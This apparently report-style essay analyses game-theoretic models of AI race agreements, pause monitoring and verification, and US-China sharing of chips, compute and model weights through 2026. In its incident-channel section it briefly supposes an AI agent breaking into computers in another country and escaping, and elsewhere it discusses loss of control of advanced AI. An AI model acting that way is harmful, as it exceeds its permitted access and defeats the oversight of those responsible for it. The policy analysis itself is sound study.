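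## Models of agreements between AI rivals

If two states agreed to limit AI, much would depend on how quickly the state behind in the race could catch up, just as much depended on restart times in the nuclear cases. Stafford and Trager use a formal model of such a race to derive the pact they illustrate with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They labelled the 2022 text preliminary, and several of its results come from computed examples rather than general proofs.

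### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

Two states accumulate discoveries in AI, and one starts ahead. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state knew has a fixed chance of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains something in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss in every later period.
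4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state gets the full benefit of a discovery that only it has made, but half the benefit once its rival also has it, so the leader loses by sharing.

Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also face fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying untested technology.

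#### Why cash fails where sharing works

If the leader paid the laggard in cash instead, the gap would widen with every discovery the leader made. Suppose a laggard ten discoveries behind would give up racing even without being paid. Once the gap reached ten, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. Foreseeing this, the laggard would start racing at a gap of nine, while it still had a chance. The leader therefore wouldn't pay at nine either, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment, as in a staged exchange with no penalty after the last step. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard could take the money and race.

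Sharing keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing is as strong after 50 discoveries as it was at the start. The leader therefore has just as much reason to keep sharing.

Cash deals are harder to sustain when research moves quickly. If the leader makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, a gap of nine lasts only 2.5 periods on average. If it makes one in 2 percent of periods, the payments would continue for another 50 periods on average, and the laggard might be content to take them. Stafford and Trager find some cases where either cash or sharing works and some where only cash does. Only sharing works when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off.

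They mention in a footnote that the leader could instead let the laggard use its technology remotely without revealing how it works. Remote access would probably work more like a cash payment, because a laggard that can use a system but cannot build one still falls behind.

#### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In the model, a laggard that is far behind is the easiest to keep out of a race if ordinary discoveries are worth little, because it then has no reason to pay for research. If they are worth more, the laggard will do research however far behind it is, and the leader has to offer it something to stop. A laggard close behind will refuse the offer because its chance of winning is too good, and a leader far ahead won't make one because it has too little to fear.

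In one example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. If both states raced, the laggard would win about 35 percent of the time from a gap of one discovery, 24 percent from a gap of two and 17 percent from a gap of three. A deal is possible only at a gap of two, because the laggard prefers to race at a gap of one and the leader prefers not to share at a gap of three or more.

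If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader will not share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make a race easier to prevent, because the leader will give up more to be certain of winning. This result is hard to apply because two governments would have to agree that the gap was two discoveries and not one or three, and Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure it.

#### Cheating, and what happens after the breakthrough

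In another version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is researching, although an accident would reveal it. Some deals still survive, for instance when the breakthrough is many periods away or accidents are very harmful, because secret research then brings the laggard little. In a further version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share one on a fixed schedule. Such a deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that makes no discoveries for several periods may run out of things to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from a broken promise.

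The deal also ends with the leader's victory. In the example, the laggard accepts a loss of 4 in every period after the breakthrough, because racing would probably bring the same loss and add others along the way. The game stops there, so Stafford and Trager do not consider whether the leader could promise in advance to use its victory moderately. They also leave out attacks and sabotage, which a laggard might prefer to racing or signing.

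### Pauses and the shrinking response window

The leader in that deal keeps advancing, whereas both states would stop under a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that the balance between them could still change during a pause. Both states would go on accumulating compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A state that secretly broke the pause in its second year could therefore advance faster than one that broke it in the first month.

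Gan's main example has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to pick up. If research speeds stay constant, a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped after

ln(1 + u)/k months,

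where k is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is how much diffusion contributes at the start compared with the follower's own research. With k = 0.13 and u = 3.9, the follower needs about 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

In the full model, compute doubles every six months, but research has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. The response window, the time the leader has to answer a breakout before the follower catches up, falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Over those two years, an outside observer would see no change in the gap between the two states' AI models.

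#### The monitoring game

The two states then play a game about whether to keep the pause. They first agree on how intensively to monitor each other and pay for the monitoring. Each then decides whether to comply or advance in secret. If monitors detect a breakout within the response window, the other state can restart its own programme.

Gan assigns each state a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for full control over what follows, which the states expect to split equally unless one breaks out successfully. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These values, with an assumed risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything for both, give the following payoffs:

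| Outcome for one state | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

A state that discovers a breakout will resume racing because it values racing more than waiting, so its threat to enforce the agreement is credible. A state tempted to break out gets 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it breaks out and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if it is. Complying and breaking out are equally attractive when the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent. If the window for catching a breakout is w months long, reaching that chance requires 0.383/w expected findings per month.

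Each state's payoff is 1.5 higher under the pause than in a race. Monitoring lowers that payoff by 27 for each expected finding per month, so a state will accept at most 0.056 expected findings per month. That rate is just enough to deter a breakout when catch-up time is 6.9 months, the level it falls to in month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed for deterrence would lower each state's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

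In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, cooperation is supportable until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, it would be supportable until month 31.8. By then the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the pause, so the leader's scheduled restart would come first and the game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. If slow decisions delayed restarting by two months, cooperation would be supportable only until month 10.9.

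Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. A state that broke out would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and the pause holds only because breaking out isn't worth it on average. If the chance of success were cut to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each state would lose about 5.2, more than three times what it gains. A government that could not accept any real chance of being overtaken would therefore reject an agreement that is workable in the model.

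#### Rivals with similar compute

The most relevant result for sharing concerns a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind. It relies entirely on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes, and it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original monitoring cost, the two states cannot start a pause. At half that cost they can, but Gan's formula implies the pause would last only about five months.

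States with equal compute and capability have no lead to erase, so a breakout puts the cheater ahead at once. In Gan's analysis, whether a pause can be sustained therefore depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead requires a year of progress at full speed, the pause can be sustained until month 12.4. If six months of such progress is enough, no pause is possible.

#### How much weight the dates can bear

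The calibration is illustrative. Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring without data, and took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a published scenario. In the model, the window shrinks because compute grows, but the date of month 18.9 depends on all of these numbers. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the date would be month 10.9.

The model counts only the financial cost of monitoring. It leaves out the loss of security from being inspected, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that loss would lower what states are willing to accept. The reduction would probably be larger for more intrusive inspections, which a shrinking window requires.

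Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat in itself. In the underlying simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start and overtakes the waiting leader still loses the longer race, because it can no longer learn from the leader and its own research is slow. The leader finishes in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive and the window would be far less important. Gan fixes the growth of compute in advance, although an agreement could limit it. If the states stopped adding chips, the window would stop shrinking.

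### When sharing helps and when it hurts

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard must be close enough to the leader for its threat to be credible. In Gan's model, a follower that can catch up sooner leaves the leader less time to respond. Neither paper combines the two effects, so the comparison below is an inference from both models.

The case for sharing discoveries depends first on whether the leader is still advancing. In Stafford and Trager's deal it is, so without sharing, the laggard would fall further behind and lose its ability to threaten the leader. During a pause, the laggard's threat grows even without sharing, because its compute grows. Sharing discoveries would strengthen that threat further and shorten the leader's window to respond. Sharing therefore suits agreements that restrain one side better than agreements that stop both.

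If the leader keeps advancing, the laggard's catch-up time has to fall within a range. Suppose that sharing reduces the leader's payoff by 1 a month, and that a laggard that reached the leader's present level would reduce it by 1.2 a month from then on. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the leader does better to keep sharing if the laggard would take less than about 18 months to catch up. Gan's example puts the lower limit at 6.9 months. Sharing therefore helps a laggard that would otherwise fall more than 18 months behind, but it is dangerous if it brings the laggard within about seven months of the leader.

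If the laggard would do only 1.05 of harm a month, the upper limit falls to about five months, which is below the lower limit, so no gap makes both promises credible. Cheaper monitoring widens the range by reducing the lower limit, to about 3.4 months if the cost is halved. Any delay in responding raises the lower limit by the length of the delay.

Sharing could still help during a pause if it gave the follower more to lose. When Gan assumes the leader would end up with 60 percent of control after a race, the pause is supportable only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from a pause that preserves those shares. With equal shares, the pause is supportable until month 18.9.

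If a transfer made the shares equal but also raised the speed of the follower's own research from 13 percent of the leader's to 27 percent, the pause would last until month 8.0 instead of month 2.9, by Gan's figures. If the transfer raised it to 42 percent, the pause would last only until month 2.5. In this example, sharing lengthens the pause as long as it no more than roughly triples the follower's research speed. The true limit is probably lower, because Gan assumes that the follower learns less from the leader as its own research improves, which may not happen in a real transfer.

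The balance also depends on what the leader shares, because chips speed up everything the follower does, including a secret programme. Without diffusion, a pause at the original monitoring cost needs a lead of at least 4.9 months over a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute, 7.3 months over one with half, and 11.6 months over one with equal compute. A leader that shared enough chips to raise its rival from a quarter of the leader's compute to half would therefore need a lead about two and a half months longer.

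Safety knowledge is the easiest case. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader during the pause, Gan estimates that the lower risk of catastrophe would keep cooperation supportable until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Cooperation lasts longer because, in the model, safety knowledge does not speed up capability research. In practice, some safety research also makes AI systems more useful, and sharing it would reduce the gain.

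### Promising restraint before gaining overwhelming power

Stafford and Trager's game ends when the leader reaches its breakthrough, but the laggard's worst fears are about what the leader would do afterward. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use such a breakthrough to destroy them as independent states. They doubt that AI will give any country that much power. But a government that feared a rival would gain such power could attack before the breakthrough, as the declining side does in Fearon's and Powell's models.

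One of two obstacles to agreements between AI rivals is the power-shift problem, in which a promise has to bind a state that has become much stronger since making it. A fine that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. A reputation for breaking promises matters less to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. American voters also may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary.

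The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may later turn aggressive, because elections replace leaders and people who gain unusual power may come to want different things. In the formal version, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of this change is no more than its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 1 and 20, the rival attacks when the chance exceeds 5 percent.

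#### Why expensive gestures do not reassure

Governments often show resolve by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops. Such spending is a poor sign of restraint, because an aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from being left in peace until it is strong, so it will match whatever a restrained government would spend. Patell and Guest show that a rival therefore cannot tell which kind of government it faces from money spent now or committed unconditionally for later.

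A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word can work, but it has to be at least as large as everything an aggressive government would gain by domination. Ordinary public promises are unlikely to reach that level. The proposals that might are more unusual:

- Escrow. The United States would put something valuable in another country's hands and lose it if it attacked a rival. Patell and Guest think AI chips are a promising choice, because their owner could go on using them remotely while the host country could seize or destroy them.
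- Weapons that work only in defence. Such a weapon would fire only after detecting an attack, or would disable itself outside a set area. The second is easier to build, because the weapon needs to know only where it is and not who started the war.
- Automatic penalties. A first strike would trigger a mechanism that locked or destroyed important American assets, such as military data centres.
- AI systems that cannot or will not help to dominate other countries. This would remove the option altogether if it worked.

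The escrow proposal shows how hard the power-shift problem is. If the chips held abroad were a tenth of American compute today, and total compute doubled every six months as Gan assumes, their share would fall to about 0.6 percent after two years. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the escrow as the economy grows, but that is another promise a future government would have to keep. A state strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the chips back, if it acted before the host could destroy them.

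AI systems that refuse to help with military work would provide the most complete guarantee, but it would also be the hardest to believe. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would have to check that all known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Even a system with no obvious military use could invent technology that had one, or help design a successor without the limits.

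#### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure whether AI can bring overwhelming power, whether the United States will get it first, or whether the United States would use it to dominate. With the costs above, the rival stays at peace as long as it thinks the probability of all three is below 5 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance that such power is possible and a 40 percent chance that the United States would reach it first, it can tolerate up to a 25 percent chance that an American government would abuse it. Modest measures might then be enough to keep the peace, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow.

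A rival that expects to catch up needs the leader's promise of restraint to hold only until it does. Stafford and Trager's model leaves out this argument for sharing. A laggard that stays two discoveries behind would be at the leader's mercy for less time than one that had stood still, so the leader would not have to keep its promise for as long. But a government would gain nothing from being close behind if it believed the leader would win permanently with its first breakthrough.

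### Pausing out of self-interest

These models mostly treat AI as something each state would like to have first. Other authors argue that if a state could lose control of the most advanced AI, it may prefer not to race even without an elaborate agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the competition a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather pause if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. They argue that an AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army would also endanger the state that built it, so the usual reason for racing is also a reason for caution. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

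They think states could verify such a pause because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. By Vaynman and Volpe's tests, such a project would be a good candidate for inspection. The claim is doubtful for the hardware, since companies use the same kinds of chips to run commercial models.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quantify the argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing speeds a state up, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be catastrophic for both. A state that pauses can still win, without this risk.

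The result depends on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and the better-placed state is likely to win, the formulas give these ranges:

| How bad catastrophe is, relative to the value of a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
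| More than 8.9 times | Each pauses whatever the other does |

The thresholds fall when winning matters less or when the outcome of the race is harder to predict. They are higher for a state that is far behind, which will pause alongside the leader only if it considers catastrophe more than four times as bad as winning is good. In Stafford and Trager's model, a distant laggard sometimes gives up on its own because research is expensive. But in this model the laggard's only downside from racing is the risk of catastrophe, so even a small chance of winning tempts it.

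Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements, opinion polls and government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear a loss of control. These show growing concern, but not that any government considers the danger worse than losing to a rival. The threshold of 1.6 also depends heavily on the assumption that pausing removes all risk. It would rise to about 6 if a state that paused still had a 10 percent chance of losing control when it eventually won, and if racing gave the same head start.

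Fear of catastrophe also weakens the threat that enforces a pause. Gan replaces the payoffs in the monitoring game with the higher risks from the simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. After a breakout, the leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race survivable. Two states that were equally afraid might not need the threat. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the danger the same way, but if one fears it much less, it can break the pause knowing that the other will not respond.

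## Sharing chips, computing time and models between the United States and China

The United States and China have announced no agreement to limit AI development or share compute. By late November 2026 they had started a dialogue about AI risks and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, and their presidents had made general statements about keeping AI under control. American companies had also sold China some older AI chips, under rules that changed several times.

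### The talks of autumn 2026

The AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, citing China's commerce ministry, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set it up within their existing trade consultations and held a first session. The two governments then announced another exchange for November and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House using Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the September summit also produced a $30 billion arrangement for cutting tariffs on both sides, and the two countries had agreed to extend their trade truce by two months.

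Tying the safety talks to trade gives each government something to withhold if the other breaks a promise about AI. It also means that a quarrel over tariffs could end the talks.

An incident channel requires both governments to agree on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist whom VOA interviewed, suggested that a government might report an AI agent that had broken into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report such events. Triolo thought the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. This is a small-scale version of the inspection problem, because a report on how an agent escaped also reveals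 something about the agent to the rival.

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, exchange good practices for testing advanced models and establish the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Officials announced less than this afterwards. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no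 details about them.

None of these statements limits the size of a training run or a stock of chips, and none carries a penalty. Neither side has yet had to give up anything valuable, so the talks provide little evidence of whether a real limit would hold.

### American chip sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and since 2025 it has also used the restrictions in trade negotiations. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits, and sales stopped. In July the administration said it would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers could not easily buy elsewhere.

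In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sent to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. The cap tied China's supply to America's, so the United States would add at least two chips of this class for every one China added. A state worried about its relative strength would want a cap of this kind.

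In practice the Chinese government set the tighter limit. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, under import licences that the Chinese government granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

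Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. She did not say why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Three days later Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none.

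If five companies had received 10,000 H200s each, China would have taken in 50,000, a twelfth of the number waiting in Hong Kong. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. The Chinese government turned down much of the capability on offer, apparently because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and depend less on American ones. This differs from the bargaining models, in which the receiver always wants more capability.

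### Computing time rented abroad

A company can use an AI chip without owning it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips rented time on them in nearby countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity did not count as an export.

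On 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, BIS reversed this with a new rule. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the receiving data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. In The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, says the rule "sets everyone back in China".

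The rule also applies to chips that American companies exported long ago. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs permission if it later begins using its chips for Chinese customers above the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can therefore try to withdraw computing time without recovering the chips, but it needs foreign operators to obey.

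BIS also claims that such arrangements had been illegal since 2023. Yet WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Whatever the courts decide, Chinese customers have seen an American agency declare a service illegal years after telling the industry that its rules did not cover such services. They would therefore have reason to doubt a promise of access in a future agreement.

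### American models and openly published weights

American companies do more than the American government to keep the leading models from Chinese users. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The Biden administration created an export classification for model weights in January 2025, but the government never enforced the rule that contained it, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

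Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone with suitable chips can run and alter them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. On that estimate, giving China year-old American weights would add little to what it already has, while giving it the newest weights would eliminate the remaining lead in model capability at once. Even with equally capable models, a country with more chips can run many more copies, and publishing weights does not remove that advantage.

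American hardware may have helped to keep the gap this small. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Such patterns would not show whether a developer had smuggled the chips or rented them abroad at a time when renting seemed to be lawful.

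### Five forms of sharing

Each form of sharing carries a different risk for the giver:

| What the giver shares | Power shift | Whether the giver can take it back | Giver's enforcement threat afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Grows with each shipment; sudden if a large stock arrives at once | No, but it can stop new shipments and support | Weakens as the receiver's stock grows |
| Remote computing time | Fast, but limited by the hours sold | Yes, but not the models already trained | Strong while the receiver has no substitute |
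| Monitored access to a model | Usually gradual; larger if the model helps to design weapons or better AI | Yes, at once, but not what users have learned | Almost unchanged |
| Model weights | A jump, as large as the gap between these weights and what the receiver already has | No | Mostly the threat to withhold later models |
| What inspectors learn | Hard to predict | No | Weaker if inspectors find something their government can attack or steal |

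Chips give a less lasting advantage than territory because a delivered stock, like chips held in escrow, becomes a smaller share of total compute as the total grows, unless the receiver adds to it. Stopping shipments is therefore a real threat, but it takes effect slowly, and the receiver can meanwhile train a model that it then keeps. Deliveries planned as a steady flow can also arrive all at once. If the Chinese government approved the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong together, China would receive in weeks what the licences were meant to release gradually.

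Monitoring makes access safer for the United States, because the American provider can see what Chinese users ask, refuse questions about weapons, and watch for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them. It also makes access less valuable to China. A Chinese ministry that used an American model would reveal its plans to an American company, so it would probably keep its most important work on a weaker model of its own.

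Model weights are the clearest case of a jump, because the receiver can copy them in minutes and nobody can recall every copy. The giver can still control the size of the jump by choosing how old the weights are. Releasing each model's weights after a fixed delay would be the closest practical equivalent of Stafford and Trager's deal, in which the leader passes on an older discovery whenever it makes a new one. The delay would have to be shorter than the time China would need to match the model by itself, or the weights would be of no use to it.

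Inspectors at a data centre could in principle count chips and measure the size of the job they are running without seeing the model. Satellites can already find most large data centres, so their locations are less secret than the rooms of Saddam Hussein's palaces were. The greater danger is that an inspector finds a way to steal the model's weights or disable the cooling system.

### The dilemma of revocability

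Access that the giver can cut off protects the giver, because a receiver that breaks the terms loses it. But such access is a poor reward for restraint, because the giver could also cut off a receiver that kept the terms. If that receiver had closed its own AI programme in return for access, it would have nothing to fall back on.

Suppose a state's own programme is worth 2 a year to it, and it could close that programme in exchange for access to its rival's better systems, worth 3 a year. If the rival later cuts off access, the state gets nothing for the five years it needs to rebuild, and then 2 a year again. At a 10 percent discount rate, the state should accept the exchange only if it puts the chance of a cut-off below about 13 percent a year. If rebuilding would take ten years, the limit falls to about 8 percent.

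The receiver could instead keep its programme in reserve. If it could restart within a year, without losing anything in the meantime, it could accept a yearly risk of up to 55 percent. But the deal would then restrain the receiver very little, since it could return to the race within a year of leaving. Making access easier to revoke therefore cannot solve the problem alone, because the safer the giver becomes, the larger the reserve the receiver will want to keep.

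The United States tightened its rules in April 2025 and again in November 2026, and loosened them twice in between. A Chinese official who counted two tightenings in about 19 months would estimate a yearly risk well above 13 percent. Neither tightening cut off everything, and the first lasted only about three months. But China had made no promises about AI, so it could not have avoided either one by keeping its word.

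China's refusal of so many H200s is what we would expect from the dilemma, but it is weak evidence, because a government that only wanted to help its own chipmakers would have refused them too, even if the American supply had been secure. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, the Chinese government is giving up much better chips for independence, which suggests that it values independence a great deal or rates its own industry more highly than he does.

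If the United States cut off computing time, China could also retaliate by restricting rare-earth exports again, and shared chips would not protect American factories from that. This threat gives China a useful substitute for holding a programme in reserve, at least until American manufacturers find other suppliers. It does less for the United States, which would still need to know that China had stopped its own work.

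Existing trade restrictions can also make an offer to share technology less credible. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev doubted that the United States would share a missile shield when it was unwilling to sell him milk factories. A Chinese negotiator could likewise doubt an offer of frontier models from a president who will sell only older chips.

### Proposed designs

#### Sharing benefits without sharing power

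A giver could share what AI produces, such as medicines, cheap services or a portion of AI companies' profits, while keeping the chips and weights. This avoids most of the power shift, but it leaves the receiver dependent and falling further behind. Cash payments often fail in Stafford and Trager's model for the same reason.

Benefits are also hard to separate from military power. A model that finds faults in hospital software can find them in an air-defence network. Sharing money raises the same problem, as the argument over sanctions relief for Iran showed. Sharing benefits works best when added to a deal that already gives both sides another reason to comply.

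#### Chips that restrict their own use

Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless their owner obtains a new digital licence every few months, and chips that cannot be linked in large enough numbers to train a leading model. The licence would make a delivered chip almost as easy to revoke as rented computing time. The limit on linking would let a receiver use American chips in hospitals and factories but make a large training run much harder.

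A country receiving chips may see a remote off switch controlled by their maker as a threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. If unproven allegations were enough to provoke an official complaint, it would be hard to persuade China to accept chips with a known American off switch.

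A better design would take the decision to renew the licences away from the giver. They could renew automatically unless a body that both governments had accepted in advance found a breach. The receiver would then risk losing its chips mainly if it cheated. In the example above, the risk that matters is being cut off while complying. If automatic renewal reduced that risk from 20 percent a year to 5, the receiver could close its programme. The giver would lose some freedom but could still threaten to cut off a receiver that cheated.

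The chips would also have to resist tampering by a government with plenty of time to take them apart, and nobody has shown that they can. Keeping the chips in a third country would make tampering harder, but the host could then cut off either side. The new American rule is a recent example of a government restricting whom data centres in other countries may serve.

#### The agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

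Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, take a different approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's safe AI applications.

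The numbers are reasonably consistent. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need five years to reach the banned level. The 750 chips in the American rule on remote access would reach it in about 39 days, so a threshold designed to slow China's largest companies is much too loose for a treaty meant to stop everyone. A data centre with 100,000 chips would pass the limit in about seven hours. The same data centre would need nearly ten months for a run a thousand times larger than the limit, which is probably long enough for inspectors to notice and for the other side to respond.

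The dilemma of revocability hardly arises here, because neither state hands over chips or models or has to rely on the other's supply. Each would still have its own chips if the agreement collapsed. The main capability transferred is what inspectors learn, and they would have to learn a lot, since the ban on research covers ideas as well as machines. Checking that a laboratory is not doing forbidden research is far more intrusive than counting chips, which does not require reading anyone's notes.

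The freeze would also preserve the American advantage, much as the Washington Naval Treaty fixed Japan's fleet at 60 percent of the American one. China might ask for compensation, which would bring sharing back into the bargain. Safety research or monitored access to existing models would be the least dangerous to offer. More chips would be the most dangerous, because in Gan's model the leader has less time to respond to a breakout if the follower has more compute during the pause.

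### The case against a deal with China

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that relations would allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so China has little reason to accept limits. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins SI wins", which, if true, would make any help to China a mistake.

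In theory, the position McGuire describes could still allow a deal. Stafford and Trager found that a deal was possible only when the laggard was close enough to be dangerous and far enough behind to doubt that it would win. Even a good estimate of the gap in months would not establish whether China is in that range, because that also depends on how bad each government thinks losing would be.

Evidence of evasion is a more serious problem for any deal. Chinese developers appear to have trained models on chips that the United States bars them from having. If American officials cannot keep track of chips that an American company designed, they may do no better with chips that China makes. Supporters of a deal can answer that Chinese companies were evading American law, which their government had never promised to uphold, and that an agreement would put inspectors inside China, where export officials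 have no right to go. That is a fair answer, but it depends entirely on how much access China would grant. Sceptics would be right to distrust an agreement that relied on the methods used to enforce export controls.

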